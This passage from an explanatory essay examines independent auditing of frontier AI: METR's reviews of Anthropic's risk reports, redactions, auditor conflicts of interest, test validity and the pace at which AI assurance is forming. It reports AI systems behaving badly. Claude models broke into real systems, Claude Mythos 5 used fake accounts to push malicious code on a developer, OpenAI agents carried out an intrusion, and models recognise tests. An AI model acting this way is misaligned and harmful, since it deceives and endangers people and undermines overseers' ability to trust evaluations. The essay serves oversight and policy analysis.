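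### Why companies hold information back

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because criminals or hostile governments could use it, and other evidence, such as how much computing power the company uses, because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. For example, a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards against biological weapons would show others how to do the same.

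On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not see it. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to slow a race between companies, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason.

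METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

Experts disagree about how much that matters. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay secret, but want auditors to see them under strict conditions and report in full to company boards and sometimes regulators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies rarely share safety methods with competitors in private, so they learn from each other mainly through public reports. Publication also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for a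 company to choose a lenient evaluator. Financial auditors can rely more on private evidence because accountants have settled rules for interpreting it. AI evaluators have no such rules, so Cotra's argument seems stronger for now.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page account of the catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

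In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models probably could not do much harm in secret. It considered severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its tests. It expected little harm from the misbehaviour it already knew about, and thought its safeguards would probably stop most attempts to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledged that it could be wrong, because the models might be better at acting secretly or recognise tests more often than it believed, or might change suddenly as they grew larger.

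Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They began the review before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

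Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The reviewers could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

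A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but misleading, as it would have been for an earlier review. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. In a March review of the same model, METR (2026) had also drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. An auditor who has to decide before a release would not have evidence from public use.

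Anthropic's veto also matters, even though the company did not use it. When a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than those that were blocked. The October agreement with METR removed that problem for later assessments.

### What outside checks have found

Government evaluators in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. Preparing for an outsider's visit can also help. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

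The search had missed some records, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

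Auditors can already check whether a log is complete, whether a test took place or whether a safeguard is working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed that one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. An auditor who routinely checked the filters might have found the gap sooner, without having to settle hard questions about the model's goals.

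### Why a clean test result proves little

Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without misbehaving. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tests cannot confidently exclude:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 clean tests, the model might still misbehave in 3 cases out of 10,000. If a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

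The second assumption increasingly fails because some models can recognise a test. During a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether this is because Anthropic trained them better or because they knew they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results, so more tests of the same kind will not settle the question.

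Test results also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models, the software around them and the tools the models can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when those conditions change. Automatic checks would cover the parts that change fastest, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. A company's monitoring and decision-making change more slowly than its models, so assessments of whole companies, which METR now favours, should stay accurate for longer.

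Experts also have not agreed on what to measure. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the benchmark. Many companies' safety claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should put less effort into verifying claims and more into investigating open questions, as scientists do.

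Without agreed measures, an assessment can focus on what is easy to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes could miss the most important causes of harm and protect AI companies more than the public. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

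### How engineers gain confidence in flight controls

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where the target is much stricter. A failure that would bring down a large passenger aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can show by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target.

Engineers rely on knowledge of the design instead. They define the system and its surroundings, list the ways it could fail, and work out how bad each failure would be. They are strictest about the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. For flight-control software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, check that tests exercise every part of the code, and add backup systems in case they missed something. They then set out the reasoning and evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case,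 or safety case.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of such systems, compared these practices with AI safety frameworks in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worry that the frameworks define the system too narrowly and do not explain clearly enough which risks are tolerable. They also argue that AI assurance lacks theories that let engineers predict a system's behaviour from its design. Nobody can point to the part of a large language model that carries out the requirement "do not deceive the user". Critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to that level.

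AI companies have started to borrow the form of an assurance case. Anthropic's risk report divides its argument into numbered claims, and Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, such as "training did not incentivise subversion". This helps auditors see which claim to challenge, but it cannot provide the missing theory.

Most uses of AI do not need the reliability of a flight-control computer, since a mistake in a draft email does little harm. That comparison applies to catastrophic risks, where even one failure could be too many. Medicine offers a more hopeful precedent, because randomised trials let regulators judge drugs even when nobody knew why they worked. AI is harder to judge this way because a model may change within weeks and may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

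### Who pays the auditor

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest that affected Merrill's electrical laboratory and the Common Criteria scheme, because the company being audited pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for an easy auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between AI companies and auditors to go through a waiting period. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

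METR did its Mythos 5.1 check unpaid, and Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot beyond the computing power, equipment and workspace OpenAI provides. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but charitable funding may not be able to support audits of every leading developer for long.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Their combined investment would average about $400 million a year, roughly ten times the highest estimate of what METR, Apollo and Transluce together spend. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standards for what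 embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to comparing embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

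These criticisms of METR's power are fair, but they are less convincing as a sign that METR is lenient, because its reviews have found Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Still, public confidence should not have to depend on the character of METR's current staff.

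### Who counts as a qualified assessor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the White House accord with checks of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who is qualified to carry them out. One developer might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review, or agree a scope that leaves out the most serious risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring it customers and keep out some competitors.

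Brundage and colleagues also have potential conflicts of interest. Their paper proposes an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different grades and specialities. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI insurer AIUC and UL Solutions, a commercial company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory. Not all contributors endorsed every proposal, and people who do this work are the most likely to know what competence requires. But auditors who design their own accreditation programme may set entry requirements that suit themselves.

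The paper therefore also calls for an "auditor of auditors". The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The board inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies, and the government approves its standards. An AI version would also need government approval for its standards, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope that a non-profit could update its methods faster than a government department.

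Accountants had widely used rules long before 2002, so the board could check whether an auditor had applied them properly. An inspector of AI auditors would have little to compare their work with on the hardest questions, and accreditation could give official approval to methods that nobody has shown to work. Standards for evaluators' working conditions are further along. Transluce will describe its terms at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Accreditation could reasonably start with working conditions and information security, where auditors already have established methods. It could extend to judgements about a model's aims once researchers have better tests for them.

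## Is AI assurance forming faster or slower than its predecessors did?

In calendar years, AI assurance is forming faster than car or drug safety did. Illinois passed a law requiring audits about two years after a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT, while Congress first regulated car design 46 years after cars were in mass use. The comparison looks less favorable to AI assurance given how quickly AI spread and improved. Between ChatGPT's release and the Illinois law, the length of software tasks AI could finish grew roughly a thousandfold.

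### When AI reached a quarter of Americans

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 18 percent of American adults had used it in 2023, 23 percent in 2024, 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in February 2026. The share passed a quarter during 2024, so mass deployment dates from that year.

Pew counted people, but the figures for electricity and the internet count households. If 18 percent of adults used ChatGPT in 2023, and partners' habits were independent, then 33 percent of two-adult homes had at least one user (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). Couples tend to have similar habits, so the true figure was lower, but the share of households with a user may still have passed a quarter that year. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 39.4 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used some kind of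 generative AI in August 2024. That survey covered more products than Pew's question did and left out older people, who rarely used them.

Stricter tests of adoption give later dates. The share of Americans who use chatbots every day reached about a quarter only in 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Companies have been slower, and only about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

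The starting date is earlier if older machine-learning products count. Spam filters, shopping recommendations and voice assistants all relied on machine learning, and nearly half of American adults used voice assistants by 2017. That year is a fair starting point for checks on recommendation systems or hiring software, but a poor one for evaluators of frontier models, because people weren't worried then that voice assistants would help with cyberattacks.

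### The count in calendar years

| Milestone for AI | Year | Years from 2024 | Years from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist body: Advai | 2020 | −4 | 3 |
| First specialist bodies for frontier models: Apollo Research, METR | 2023 | −1 | 6 |
| Common standard for managing AI: ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | −1 | 6 |
| Common standard for testing frontier models | none | 2 so far | 9 so far |
| Binding requirement for hiring tools: New York City | 2023 | −1 | 6 |
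| Binding requirement for frontier developers: Illinois audits begin | 2028 | 4 | 11 |
| Maturity | not reached | 2 so far | 9 so far |

The fairest comparison is with the older industries at the same age. In 1922, two years after mass deployment, American cars had no specialist body or common design standard, and both were decades away. Medicines had an old book of purity standards that only some states enforced. Networked computing in 2000 had a government evaluation centre and an emergency response team, but no law on data breaches and no card-industry rules. AI already has evaluators, a management standard and a signed audit law.

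Only electricity was clearly ahead of AI at that age. By 1918 its laboratory had been testing products for 24 years, and insurers and cities enforced a national code. AI's closest equivalent to that code, the ISO standard, sets no minimum performance for a model. Counting from 2017 adds seven years to every AI figure, which makes AI slower than computing to reach a binding rule but still much faster than cars.

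### Measured against how fast AI spread

A four-year lag matters more when a technology spreads in two years than when it spreads in thirty. One way to allow for this is to divide the time from first sale to each milestone by the time from first sale to mass deployment. A score of 1 means the milestone arrived at the same time as mass deployment, and a score of 2 means it took twice as long.

This comparison measures from the Pearl Street power station in 1882, the Model T in 1908, the first public dial-up internet service in 1989, and ChatGPT in late 2022. It leaves out medicines because they have no date of first sale. ChatGPT took about a year and a half to reach a quarter of adults.

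| Technology | Years from first sale to mass deployment | Score for first specialist body | Score for binding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 34 | 0.4 | no single date |
| Cars | 12 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Home internet | 9 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| AI chatbots | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

The AI scores come from Apollo Research's start in May 2023 (0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.3) and the first Illinois audit duties in January 2028 (5.1 ÷ 1.5 = 3.4). The AI evaluators therefore started about as promptly as Merrill's laboratory did. Relative to how quickly each technology spread, the binding rule for AI arrives later than the one for computing did, and not much earlier than the one for cars.

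The method puts AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because people can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own, whereas a family had to wire its house or buy a car. Because the score for AI is divided by only a year and a half, moving the adoption date by a few months changes it a lot.

A steadier guide is the share of people who already used each technology when its rules arrived. Fewer than 8 percent of American homes had electricity when the national code came out in 1897. When Congress acted on cars in 1966, most households had owned a car for decades. AI is in between. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* puts use at about half in February 2026, five months before Illinois's governor signed the audit law.

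### Measured against how fast AI changed

METR's chart of task lengths is the best-known measure of how quickly AI agents improve. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take human experts longer. Its "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of about 320 minutes.

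METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks than the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and found faster growth in recent years.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Illinois's governor signed the audit law 1,314 days after ChatGPT's release. At the 131-day doubling time, that is ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth, with a margin of error of eight to twelve doublings. Even the slower 196-day doubling time gives nearly seven doublings, or about hundredfold growth.

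Cars have no measured time horizon, but prices are a rough substitute. Jovanovic and Rousseau's data imply that car prices halved every 30 years and computer prices every three years.

| Technology | From first sale to binding requirement | Halvings in price or doublings in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 58 years | 1.9 |
| Networked computing | 15 years | 5 |
| AI chatbots | 3.6 years (to signature) | 10 |

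Price and task length are different measures, so small gaps in this table aren't meaningful, but the ordering holds even at AI's slowest rate. Electricity's price also halved every 30 years, so by this arithmetic it had gone through only half a halving when the national code appeared, 15 years after Pearl Street.

Illinois's first audits come due 544 days after the law was signed. If task lengths kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 18-fold in that time, so the auditors will probably examine systems quite unlike the ones that legislators debated. At each annual audit after that, task lengths would be about seven times longer than at the previous one.

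### METR's estimate of acceleration

The pace of AI progress seems to be rising. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

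According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other developers. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

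If a company improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, an auditor must visit about every six months to cover as much change per visit as a yearly visit used to. At 1.4 times, the interval is between eight and nine months. The 89-day doubling time probably already reflects some of this acceleration, so applying the adjustment to it as well would count that part twice.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, drew a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of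 labour:

research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

Each step rests on an assumption, and staff often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. But if the estimate is even roughly right, auditors have a new disadvantage. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so outside auditors may get less speedup from their tools than the people they audit.

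### Spending on checks as a share of spending on AI

Spending is another measure of whether protection is keeping up. Worldwide, companies and governments spend roughly 4 percent of their IT budgets on security. Calculating a comparable share for AI requires a total for AI spending. The nearest solid figure is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which TechInformed puts at $412 billion for 2025.

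Figures from Gartner imply that the world spent about $1.55 billion on securing AI in 2025. That is 0.4 percent of $412 billion, a share about a tenth as large as security's share of IT spending.

This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, depending on how the market is defined. Leaving out Gartner's unexplained "other" row lowers it to 0.2 percent. Forrester's broader definition of governance software implies about $4.3 billion in 2025, which raises the figure to 1 percent. The $412 billion denominator is unreliable too, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out what thousands of other companies spend on AI. It also consists largely of data centres that last for years, while most security spending recurs annually. If only half of the $412 billion went on AI, the range would become 0.4 to 2 percent.

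All of these figures are below 4 percent, so AI probably receives less protection per dollar than ordinary IT. Some of the gap may be due to AI's youth, and nobody seems to have measured security's share of IT spending when commercial computing was four years old for comparison. The protection spending counted here also excludes companies' own safety teams. Spending on independent evaluation of frontier models is far smaller under any definition. Even if METR, Apollo Research and Transluce together spend $40 million a year, that is about $1 for every $10,000 the five companies invested.

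### Advantages that earlier checkers lacked

Merrill had to invent a testing laboratory and DeHaven had to invent crash research, but AI auditors can borrow from accountants, card-security assessors and the bodies that accredit certifiers. They also already share some tools. METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free program, so another laboratory can repeat its method more easily.

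AI developers have also been more open to outside assessors than carmakers were in the 1950s, when no carmaker let outsiders into its design offices to write a public report on the next year's models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

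An invited checker depends on the company's continued cooperation, though. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's study, on how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a team member, who declined.

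The shortage of auditors may be less severe than it looks, at least for the few companies that Illinois covers. METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. If auditing each risk took as much work as METR's study, auditing ten companies once a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or roughly 24 full-time auditors. That is a quarter of the staff of the three best-known groups. But those people already have other work, few specialise in information security or addiction, and deeper audits would take much longer.

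### Tests that wear out

The lack of settled tests is a harder problem to fix. When METR ran the same tasks on the same models with its old software and with Inspect, the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with Inspect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with Inspect. The margins of error overlap widely, but METR found that GPT-4o and one other model of the five it compared scored significantly higher with the old software. Chemists in the early 1900s similarly could not agree on how strong a sample of aconite was.

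The tests also have too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's larger set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra says she forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there," METR's Joel Becker said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. In May METR warned that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

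Electrical testers such as Merrill could use the same test for decades because fires were no hotter in 1920 than in 1894. METR needs harder tasks every few months to tell one AI model from the next.

The people who checked earlier technologies could also learn from accidents. Insurers counted burned mills, and the Cornell researchers collected data on crashes in 28 states. A catastrophe caused by AI might leave nobody able to apply the lesson, and some observers think there is very little time to prepare. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant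 contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

### Do ordinary institutions have time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform the economy, but slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to test the software, retrain its staff, and satisfy its lawyers and insurers, however good the model is. Those delays give regulators and professional bodies time to act.

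Both have since qualified the argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeated that human and organisational change sets the pace, but added that existing institutions need serious reform and that society's resilience to AI is the most neglected defence.

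Brundage and colleagues have the opposite worry, that AI development and deployment have outpaced the creation of institutions to make sure AI works safely. As evidence, they note that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. This is true, but those industries have had a century or more to build their checks. AI receives more scrutiny than cars or medicines did at the same age. The comparison with mature industries is still relevant if AI can already do as much harm as they can.

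Much of the 2026 evidence on adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but the share using it reaches half for fewer than 3 percent of job tasks. The historian Lee Vinsel goes further in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology (2026), and calls the way people are adopting generative AI so normal that it is boring.

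METR's acceleration estimate is the strongest evidence on the other side, because it bears directly on the exception Narayanan allows. Kapoor and colleagues object that such estimates rely on tasks with easily checked answers, and that AI lags badly on open-ended work. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers frontier agents had written. METR agrees that the link between its benchmarks and messier work is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is closing.

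Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A biased hiring tool does little damage until many employers buy it, so New York had time to write a rule, though a poor one. The Hugging Face intrusion required no customers, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. For dangers of that kind, the relevant pace is that of work inside a handful of companies, which hospitals and law firms cannot slow by adopting AI gradually.
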